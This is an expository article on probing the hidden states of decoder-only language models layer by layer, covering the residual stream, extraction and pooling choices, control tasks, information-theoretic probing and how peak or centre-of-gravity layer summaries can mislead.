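# Layer-by-layer probing of decoder-only language models, and what it shows about where abstractions are stored

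## What a hidden state is, and what "stored at a layer" can mean

A language model such as Llama turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers), passes them through a stack of layers that each change them, and then predicts the next piece of text. In layer-by-layer probing, researchers save the vectors after every layer and test which layers' vectors reveal some property of the text, such as whether a word names something edible, whether two things belong together, or whether two stories follow the same pattern. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train on the saved vectors while the model itself stays fixed.

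Much of this work bears on the view that early layers of a language model handle syntax, middle layers handle meaning and late layers combine information from the whole text. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) notes that this view is widespread, but most of the layer-by-layer evidence comes from older models, often BERT, in which every token can draw on the text both before and after it. Auditors also train probes to flag harmful requests, and they choose a layer for each probe before training it, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes. Both lines of work lead people to say that a model "stores" something at a layer. Whether that is true depends on what a hidden state is and what "storing" means.

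### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a Llama 3 token covers 3.94 characters on average in a sample of English text. An embedding table then maps each token to a starting vector of fixed width. Every layer takes in one vector per token and returns one of the same width. A token's hidden state after a given layer is the vector that layer returns for it.

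Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens: for each token it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, and adds up vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights. It does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Write $h_t^{\ell}$ for the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$, with $h_t^0$ for the embedding. Following the account of the Llama architecture by Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, one layer computes

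$$u_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_1^{\ell-1}),\dots,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_t^{\ell-1})\big)$$

$$h_t^{\ell} = u_t^{\ell} + \mathrm{FFN}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(u_t^{\ell})\big)$$

RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard length by dividing it by its current length and multiplying by the square root of the width. The version in the models also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The attention term stops at token $t$ because a mask sets the weight of every later token to zero, so each token draws only on itself and earlier ones. "Llama-style model" here means any decoder-only transformer built this way and trained to predict the next token.

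Both equations add to the old vector and never replace it. Unrolled, they make the hidden state a plain sum:

$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \big(a_t^k + m_t^k\big)$$

where $a_t^k$ and $m_t^k$ are the attention and feed-forward outputs of layer $k$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They draw a consequence that matters for everything to do with layers: what one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. They also saw hints that some neurons and heads do such clearing, by adding the negative of what is already there. Their detailed analysis concerns toy models of at most two layers with no feed-forward blocks, but the additive structure is the same in Llama.

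Normalisation applies only to each block's input, so it does not limit the length of the residual stream itself. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) describes how this length grows with depth. Sun and colleagues also found that a few tokens acquire enormous values in a few coordinates. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 adds these values, and that of layer 31, the second-to-last layer, cancels them. The blocks in between typically contribute two to three orders of magnitude less to the same coordinates.

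The Llama 3 models used most often in probing studies differ considerably in size. The figures below come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and the configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025).

| Model | Layers | Width of a hidden state | Relative depth of layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 3,072 | 0.36 |
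| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 0.13 |

Layer 10 is past the middle of the smallest model but near the start of the largest, so researchers often compare models by relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. *STONIC* (2026), a protocol for measuring the values that models express, reports depth this way because layer 20 may not mean the same thing in every architecture.

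Some evidence supports the convention. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) states its finding in its title. *Evolution of LLM Stages*, a student project by Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues, compared which texts each layer represents as similar in Llama models of three sizes, and also found matches at similar relative depths. However, this overall resemblance does not guarantee that any particular property peaks at the same relative depth in two models.

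### Recording the states

To extract hidden states, researchers first run the model on a text as usual, with its weights fixed. They have to choose how to format the text. Tsatsos used raw text without chat formatting or a start token, so that a base model and the chat model built from it would process exactly the same tokens.

The next step is to save the state after each layer. The simplest way is to turn on the output_hidden_states setting in the transformers library. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Model outputs*, this returns one entry for the embeddings and one for the output of each layer, so the 8B model returns 33 entries. A 100-token text then yields about 13.5 million numbers. The alternative is a hook, a small function that copies the output of a chosen part of the model whenever that part finishes running. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that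 score other models' answers, uses hooks to collect the residual stream and both blocks' outputs at the final token.

For Llama and Qwen2, the library setting returns a list in which every entry holds the raw residual stream except the last, which holds the state after the model's final normalisation. Tsatsos found this by checking the source code of version 5.19.0, and Hugging Face's documentation carries a general warning about it. Normalisation changes the state's scale, and also its direction, because the learned factors stretch some coordinates more than others. A sudden jump at the right-hand edge of a layer profile (the curve of a score across layers) may therefore come from the library rather than from the last layer. A hook on that layer avoids the problem, as does dropping the last entry.

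vLLM, a program for running models quickly, keeps the residual stream as two separate pieces, so *VERS* (2026), a method that steers a model by altering its hidden states, has to add them to get the full stream.

Papers also number layers differently. The vector that Tsatsos calls layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B is the output of the eighteenth layer, because he counts from 0, and it is entry 18 in the Hugging Face list. Bogdan records the stream as it enters each layer, so he would assign the same vector to the nineteenth. Sun and colleagues count blocks rather than layers and would label it state 37. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama 3 8B as having 33 layers, which is consistent with counting the embeddings as a layer. A difference of one layer hardly matters in an 80-layer model, but in a 16-layer model it shifts relative depth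 by 0.06, which is enough to matter when two reported peaks are a layer or two apart.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists several activations that can be saved from a layer, including the residual stream, its intermediate value between the attention and feed-forward blocks, and the output of each block. Bogdan saves the stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output. The stream holds everything accumulated so far, whereas a block's output holds only what that block contributes, so the two can give quite different layer profiles for the same property.

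### Which tokens, and how to combine them

A probe needs one vector per example, but a text has many tokens. Researchers either pick one token's hidden state or combine several into one vector, which is called pooling. Tsatsos averages the last 8 tokens of the prompt. *STONIC* keeps the last token of the prompt, the first and last tokens of the model's answer, and the average over the answer. When the tokeniser splits a word, Bogdan averages the pieces, which in his informal checks worked better than taking the last piece. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, a study of parallel stories and phrases, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) describe both averaging over a passage and taking its final token.

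The choice matters a lot in a Llama-style model, and less in BERT, where every position can draw on the whole text. One of Bogdan's test sentences is a valid analogy, "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", and another swaps the last two nouns, "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg". The two are identical up to the comma, and later tokens cannot affect earlier states, so the first six words have the same hidden states in both sentences at every layer. Only tokens after the comma can reflect whether the analogy holds, and all four nouns are available only at the last one. An average over the whole sentence mixes those few informative states with many that cannot differ between the two sentences.

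The enormous values that Sun and colleagues describe can also distort averages. If one token in twenty has a value of 1,000 in some coordinate and the rest have about 1, the average is about 51, almost all of it from that one token. When this happens in every text, the averages of unrelated texts look alike, which is one source of anisotropy (the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions regardless of the text's content).

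The last token's state can draw on everything before it, but the model also uses that state to predict the next word. Information from far back reaches it only if an attention head moves it there. Bogdan tested this by adding about 100 words of filler after his short target texts and reading the state at the filler's last word. His probes still recovered facts about the opening sentence well above chance, but from deeper layers than without the filler. Filler placed before the target had almost no effect. So the peak layer, where the profile is highest, can change with the position being read, even when the model and the property stay the same.

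### Four meanings of "where"

A claim that a model stores a relation at layer 12 can mean four things, each with its own kind of evidence.

Saying that a relation is "stored at layer 12" may mean that it is decodable there, so that a specified type of probe can predict it from that layer's hidden states. The type of probe matters because a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. Decodability also doesn't show which layer added the information. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so whatever layer 5 added will often still be there at layer 12 or 25.

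A stronger claim is that the model first computes the relation at layer 12. The tokens already determine whether the two things are related, so "computed" has to mean that the layer combines the ingredients and puts the result in a form that later layers, or a probe, can use. A jump in probe accuracy from one layer to the next suggests this, and finding the relation in a block's own output is better evidence, though not proof. When Bogdan gave Llama 3.2 3B the text "An apple", the attention outputs at "apple" revealed features of the object, such as whether it is edible, even though the only other word was an article. He suggests that the word's existing state shapes what attention returns, which would mean the information was already in the stream.

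Third, the model may use the relation from layer 12, so that changing it there changes the output. Only an intervention can show this. A common one is activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another and measures how the output changes. McGovern and colleagues repeat the warning in Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review of probing that a model does not necessarily use what a probe finds.

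The most literal sense of storage concerns the weights. Hidden states exist only while the model processes a text; weights remain afterwards. Zhang and colleagues describe a common view of the feed-forward block as a memory made of keys and values. For a normalised input $x$, its output is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_j s_j(x)\, v_j, \qquad s_j(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$$

The weight vectors $g_j$ and $u_j$ determine which inputs activate neuron $j$, and an active neuron adds $v_j$ to the stream. SiLU is a smooth function that lets positive values through and damps negative ones. The 8B model has 14,336 such neurons in every layer. Testing this claim requires work on the weights themselves, for instance editing them and checking what the model can no longer do, because a probe on hidden states does not test it.

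An invented example shows how far apart the four can be. Suppose a 28-layer model processes "A leaf and a deer", and we want to know where it stores the fact that the deer would eat the leaf. The feed-forward weights of layer 4 link deer to plant-eating. In layer 9, an attention head brings information about the leaf to the token "deer", and the feed-forward block combines the two. A probe can read the result at "deer" from layer 9 to the end, and does best at layer 13. Layer 20 is the only later layer that depends on the result, so erasing it just before layer 20 changes the next word, while erasing it just after has no effect. Layers 4, 9, 13 and 20 could each be described as where the relation is stored. Yet no layer's weights contain the relation itself, only a fact about deer and a way of combining facts. The same is presumably true of an analogy between two stories that are new to the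 model.

Gandikota and colleagues found gaps of this sort when they ran several tests on models of different sizes. Tracing facts by intervention placed them at nearly the same relative depth in every model. Blocking attention from a question's subject to its final token did the most damage in layers about 40% to 70% of the way up. In the larger models, probes could predict the answer from early layers, but interventions had little effect on the output until 7 to 9 layers later. They suspect that probes may pick up the first faint traces of an answer, and they say their data and models were very limited. Even so, a probing study and an intervention study of the same model could report different layers and both be right.

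### What counts as abstract

"Abstraction" is as ambiguous as "stored". In one tradition it means linguistic level, with word forms and syntax at the bottom and meaning above. The classic BERT result, that syntax appears in earlier layers than meaning, uses this sense. McGovern and colleagues also cite later work that found grammatical features spread throughout the layers of GPT-2. Bogdan instead defines abstraction by the number of items involved, from a feature of one object to a relation between two to an analogy among four.

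Others use "abstraction" to mean how general a category is, as when "apple" falls under "fruit" and "fruit" under "food". McGovern and colleagues describe an older system that abstracted in this way, representing both a lion watching a bull and a fox observing a crow as a predator stalking its prey. Their own story task requires abstraction from wording, so two stories count as parallel if they illustrate the same proverb, even when their characters, setting and vocabulary all differ. Multilingual studies go further and look for hidden states that stay the same when a text is translated.

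These scales can rank the same ability differently. Agreement between a subject and its verb relates two words, so it ranks above "apples are edible" by Bogdan's count and below it by linguistic level. Recognising that "dog" and "chien" mean the same thing involves a single concept, so it ranks low by Bogdan's count but high by independence from wording. If one study finds syntax at layer 5 and another finds analogies at layer 12, the two results do not show that abstraction increases with depth, even if the texts, token positions and probes were comparable.

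Bogdan ran into this problem within a single study. In his filler experiment, he could read from the deeper layers whether two objects from the opening sentence were related. The signal for this same simple two-item relation peaked in earlier layers when he read it immediately. He doubts that the filler result counts as abstraction, because the deep layers may only be carrying a compressed record of the earlier text.

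## How trained probes work and what their layer scores can show

Most claims that a model holds some property at a particular layer rest on probe accuracy. Researchers train a separate probe at each layer, score it on new examples, and compare the scores across layers. They have disagreed since at least 2019 about what a high score means, and how they interpret the scores affects which layer ranks highest.

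### Training a linear probe

The most common probe is linear. For a property with several classes, such as a word's part of speech, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it as

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(A h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $A$ has one row of weights per class, and $b$ holds one constant per class. Each row gives its class a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With only two classes, a single weight vector is enough:

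$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The linear probe only measures how far a state lies along the direction $w$ and converts that distance into a probability. If no flat boundary separates the two classes, the probe will make mistakes however long it trains.

Training means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$J = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

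The first term is the cross-entropy, which is large when the probe gives the true label a low probability. The second term keeps the weights small, which matters because hidden states are wide. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights and a constant, so it can almost always fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 training examples. Accuracy on the training set is therefore not useful evidence.

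Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) give an example of careful probe training in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They probed states from texts in which Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step before answering. They first rescaled each coordinate to the same mean and spread, since otherwise a few coordinates with huge values would dominate the penalty. They then split the questions into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. A random split of the states would have put near-copies of the training states in the test set, because states from one chain of reasoning resemble each other. They chose $\alpha$ from eight values using only the training groups.

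Only 17% of Llama's states had the positive label on average, so a probe that always predicted the negative label would be 83% accurate. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore report the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

Some researchers use a small neural network as the probe, usually with one or two hidden layers. It can draw curved boundaries, so it can detect properties that a linear probe misses. Much of the dispute over probing is about the fact that such a probe can also compute more of the answer itself, rather than reading it from the model's activations.

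### Information cannot grow with depth, but access can

Write $H^{\ell}$ for the states of all tokens after layer $\ell$. The model computes $H^{\ell}$ from $H^{\ell-1}$ with fixed weights and no randomness. Mutual information, $I(T;H)$, measures in bits how much knowing $H$ reduces uncertainty about a label $T$. A basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, then gives

$$I(T;H^{\ell}) \le I(T;H^{\ell-1}) \le \dots \le I(T;H^{0}) \le I(T;\text{text})$$

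*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) lists this among the results of information theory that clash with intuitions about machine learning. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) goes further. It argues that if no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, a sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors, so BERT's states hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. The argument ignores rounding error and isn't specific to BERT.

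When probe accuracy rises from 60% at layer 5 to 90% at layer 12, the information has become easier for that probe to extract. The full set of states at layer 12 does not hold more information about the text than the full set at layer 5.

A linear probe can score at chance even when a layer's state fully determines the label. In the smallest example, the state contains two bits, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the label is 1 when they differ (the XOR of the two bits). The state holds one bit of information about the label, which is all there is. But no straight line separates the cases (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). A line placed by hand gets at most three of the four right. A linear probe trained on cross-entropy does worse, because its loss is lowest when every weight is zero and all four cases get a probability of one half, so it scores 50%.

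Now let the next layer compute

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Two neurons can do this. The result is 0 when the bits match and 1 when they differ. With $c$ added to the state, a linear probe puts all its weight on it and scores 100%. The information was one bit before and is one bit now. A probe with two hidden neurons of its own would have scored 100% at both layers, and its profile would have been flat.

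Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, use predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information, which counts only the information that a specified family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$ can use. Unlike mutual information, it can increase through computation. For example, if $\mathcal{V}$ is the family of linear probes, computing XOR raises the $\mathcal{V}$-information about the XOR label from 0 bits to 1.

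The inequality covers all the tokens' states together. A single token's state can gain information, because attention brings in material from other positions. Put $a$ at the first token and $b$ at the second, and read only the second token:

| State of the second token | Information about the label | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, which holds only $b$ | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |
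| After attention brings in $a$ | 1 bit | 50% | 100% |
| After the feed-forward block computes $c$ | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |

The information arrives in the second row, but a linear probe can't detect it until the third. Researchers often probe a single token in a Llama-style model, and a score that rises across layers can then reflect either information arriving at that token or information already there becoming linearly readable. In Bogdan's analogies, the last noun's embedding holds nothing about the other three nouns, so the early part of its profile must partly reflect information arriving. Comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear one at the same position helps separate the two steps, provided there are enough examples to train the nonlinear probe well.

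### The dispute over controls

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it may learn the task itself from them. Hewitt and Liang set out to measure how much this learning contributes to a probe's score. They tested part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags, on ELMo, a language model from before the transformer era with two contextual layers.

Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps it wherever the word appears. "Run" might always count as a preposition, for instance. No language model has any reason to encode such an assignment, so the probe has to memorise it word by word. They define selectivity as

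$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was 0.1 points more accurate on real tags but had a much larger capacity to memorise. On the harder task of finding which word each word in a sentence grammatically depends on, it scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, a common way to restrain such probes, did little to raise selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity on tagging to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

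The ranking of the layers depended on the measure. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer is closer to the raw words, so a probe can more easily identify the word and guess its tag from that. Results from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors support this explanation. A linear probe on that network was 96.3% accurate, almost as accurate as on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

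Pimentel and colleagues objected to the whole approach. If probing is meant to estimate how much information a state holds about a label, then any probe $q$ gives a lower bound,

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

where $R$ is the state, $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's cross-entropy. The better the probe, the tighter the bound, so researchers should use the best probe they can train. On this view "the state encodes the tag" and "the probe learned to tag" describe the same fact. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning words is part of knowing a language, and they pointed out that a plain lookup table is the ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task.

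They agreed that a probe needs a baseline, but proposed changing the input instead of the labels. Their control function replaces each contextual state with a vector that stays the same for a word in every sentence, such as one from the older fastText method. The difference between the two scores is an estimate of how much information context adds. For English parts of speech, context added 0.16 bits to a total of 3.61. BERT beat fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish the estimated gain was -0.13 bits, although the true gain can't be negative because the contextual state determines the word. The probe had too little data to make full use of BERT's vectors.

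That negative number shows the limit of the objection. Perfect probes would give every layer the same score, so the profile would be a flat line that reflects only the language, not the model. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and recommend that researchers study ease of extraction instead. A layer profile already measures ease of extraction. The limits on the probe are part of that measurement, so researchers need to state them and keep them the same at every layer.

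Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found a way to put a number on ease. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first small block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on. With $n$ labels, $K$ classes and blocks ending at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total cost in bits is

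$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. If a few examples are enough to learn the rule, later blocks cost almost nothing and $L$ is small. If the probe has to memorise, it keeps paying. A second version charges for the probe's weights directly, and the two versions agreed closely. Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

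| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Accuracy barely distinguishes real tags from random ones, but at layer 1 the random tags take more than five times as many bits. At layer 0 the probe is actually more accurate on random tags, yet the real tags still have the shorter code length. The method doesn't settle which layer is best. Layer 1 has the highest accuracy and the shortest code length for real tags, but layer 2 has higher selectivity (7.9 against 5.6) and a larger gap between real and random code lengths. The choice depends on whether the question is how easily a probe can learn the tags or how far it can do so without relying on the identity of the word.

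Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two camps. They split the probe's cross-entropy into parts:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities. A low cross-entropy can come from an informative state or from a probe that fits well, so Hewitt and Liang's distinction has a mathematical basis. Zhu and Rudzicz then showed that the control task and the control function have errors of the same form when both use cross-entropy. With ideal randomisation, these errors differ only by constants.

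Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments give weaker support than their paper's summary suggests. Across more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.09 to 0.16. They call this high agreement because correlations are just as low when a single criterion is measured by accuracy and then by cross-entropy. With correlations this low, the two criteria would usually pick different probes.

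The proof also assumes that the random labels are independent of the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang's random tags violate this assumption because they depend on the word, which hidden states encode. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity would have ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. Control accuracy may therefore fall with depth because word identity becomes harder to read from the hidden states, which would raise selectivity even if accuracy on the real property stayed the same.

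### Controls in current work

Despite the debate over selectivity, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents it as the way to check a probe. The choice of what to randomise has changed. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested small models on tasks such as parity, an XOR over a string of bits, and trained control probes after swapping whole sequences of labels between examples. The control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502 on parity, where guessing gives 0.5, and showed no trend across layers. The real probes scored at least 0.9997. This gap makes it unlikely that the probes learned the task themselves instead of reading the answer from the model's activations.

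Language data are messier, and the right control depends on which shortcut a probe could use. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiment, the shortcut was token position. They copied a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into a second run, where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the state by whether that answer was correct. States from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position in the text.

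They trained two control probes for each task and layer. The origin control gives all states at the same position one random label, so the only way to solve it is to recover the position. This is Hewitt and Liang's design with position in place of the word. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Every position keeps its exact success rate, but the link between a state and its own outcome is gone. At layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 25 tasks, the results were:

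| Probe | AUROC | Real probe's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.221 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.284 |

The states contain information about position, but a probe that uses only each position's success rate scores just 0.552, so most of the real probe's score must come from other information. That information could still be simple, such as whether the token is a number, because shuffling breaks the link to the token's identity as well as to anything more abstract.

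The real probe's score rises from 0.819 at layer 27 to 0.836 at layer 29, while the within-position control stays at about 0.55, so better access to position does not explain the improvement. Because every label requires a separate run of the model, the study covers only three late layers and can't show where the signal first appears.

A layer profile needs a baseline even when no particular shortcut is suspected. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) trained probes to tell two sets of texts apart, aiming to detect whether a model had seen one of them in training. On comparison sets where training exposure played no role, accuracy still varied with depth, by up to 29.1 points when the two sets came from different periods. The variation was larger when the texts differed more on the surface, with a correlation of 0.87 over six comparisons. A clear peak in the middle layers can therefore come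 from differences in topic or wording.

To correct for this, Braun subtracts the profile of a matched baseline, then tests what is left by shuffling the labels and refitting the probe many times. The baseline was also unstable. When Braun re-estimated it with different random splits of the data, it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the shuffled results did. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value of the study's one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Many probing papers report a single split, so a difference of a point or two between layers in such a paper may disappear with a different split.

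### Summing up a profile in one number

Researchers often reduce each property's profile to a single depth so that they can compare many properties. The best-known example is *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), the source of much of the belief that language models handle syntax in early layers and meaning in later ones. Tenney and colleagues probed BERT on eight labelling tasks, giving the probe only the vectors of the words being labelled, and used two methods to locate each task among the layers.

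Scalar mixing trains one probe on a blend of all layers. For token $i$ the blend is

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{\ell}, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(a)$$

where training sets the overall scale $\gamma$ and the numbers $a_0,\dots,a_L$ together with the probe. The weights $s_\ell$ add up to one, and a high weight suggests that the probe finds that layer useful. The centre of gravity is their average layer:

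$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

Cumulative scoring trains a series of probes. The first sees only the embeddings, the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full model. Tenney and colleagues took the improvement from each added layer and averaged the layer numbers with these improvements as weights:

$$\Delta_\ell = \mathrm{Score}(P_\ell) - \mathrm{Score}(P_{\ell-1}), \qquad \text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

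On the 24-layer BERT-large, both methods put parts of speech first, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). This matches the order in which older language-processing software ran its steps. The order was roughly the same on the 12-layer BERT.

The two methods gave different depths. For many tasks, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that can be solved with shallow cues; the embeddings alone were enough for 89% of part-of-speech tags. Some semantic tasks had no clear location, because the mixing weights were close to uniform. These included relations between nouns and fine-grained properties of the participants in an event. Uniform weights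 over layers 0 to 24 give a centre of gravity of 12, which could be mistaken for a finding about the middle layers, so Tenney and colleagues also reported how far each set of weights departed from uniform.

The order in individual sentences could differ from the average. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They switched to labelling it as an organisation, the sports team, only after its semantic role had become clear.

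Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined this study and a similar one by Jawahar and colleagues, and concluded that the separation into stages "lacks conclusive empirical support". They built a probe called GridLoc that also takes account of token position, the stage of the probe's training and the random seed, and found regularities stronger than those tied to depth. They think BERT's structure reflects linguistic structure, but they dispute layer depth as the explanation. The pipeline result is an ordering of averages taken from broad, overlapping profiles, so modest variation from seeds or positions could affect it a good deal.

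Scalar mixing has two further problems in a Llama-style model. The norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so a small weight on a late layer can contribute more to the mix than a large weight on an early one, unless the researcher rescales the states first. Neighbouring layers also hold very similar states, because each layer only adds to the stream. Shifting weight between them therefore barely affects the probe's performance, which makes the individual weights hard to interpret.

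Even with perfect weights, very different profiles can have the same centre of gravity. In a 24-layer model, it is 12 whether all the weight is on layer 12 or half is on layer 0 and half on layer 24. The expected layer can also go wrong, because adding a layer sometimes lowers the score, as Tenney and colleagues saw near the top of BERT. If a probe gains ten points at layer 4 and loses one at layer 24, its expected layer is (40 − 24)/9, or about 1.8, where the probe gained nothing.

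A simpler summary trains a separate probe at each layer and weights the layer numbers by accuracy. It has a strong pull towards the middle. The table works this out for five invented profiles of a two-class property in a 32-layer model:

| Accuracy at layers 1 to 32 | Accuracy-weighted centre | Centre after subtracting 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% everywhere | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 90% at layers 15–18, 50% elsewhere | 16.5 | 16.5 |
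| 90% at layers 1–4 and 29–32, 50% elsewhere | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 90% at layers 1–8, 50% afterwards | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% at layers 1–8, 90% afterwards | 18.0 | 20.5 |

The first three profiles share only their symmetry, yet they have the same centre of gravity. The last two are mirror images of each other, but their plain centres are only 3.5 layers apart because the 50% accuracy that comes from guessing counts at every layer. Subtracting that 50% moves the centres to 4.5 and 20.5. But the correction makes the centre unstable for weak properties, because noise determines where it falls when accuracy is around 51%. A centre of gravity near mid-depth therefore means little without the profile itself.

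### Peak layers across 25 models

The alternative is to report the peak layer. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reading Between the Layers*, training linear and nonlinear probes at every layer of 25 models on 13 datasets. They averaged each of the 617 resulting profiles over three random seeds and sorted the peaks by whether they fell in the first, middle or last third of the model.

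Where the probe scores peaked depended heavily on how the researchers turned a text into one vector. With average pooling, 61.1% of profiles peaked in the first third of the layers, while 66.8% peaked in the last third with the CLS readout. CLS is a special token that encoders such as BERT place at the start of a text to serve as a summary. It has no meaning of its own, so anything a probe finds there must have arrived through attention, which gathers information from the text over multiple layers. An average includes every word's vector from the beginning, and the words alone provide much of the information needed for tasks like sorting news by topic.

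The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Batra and colleagues used average pooling only for classifying single texts but used CLS for all four kinds of task. Within single-text classification alone, the difference is in the same direction: average pooling came within one percentage point of its best score in the first third of the model in 83.2% of profiles, compared with 20.6% for CLS. Two studies may therefore be describing the same model behaviour even if one reports an early peak from averaged states and the other reports a late peak from a summary token.

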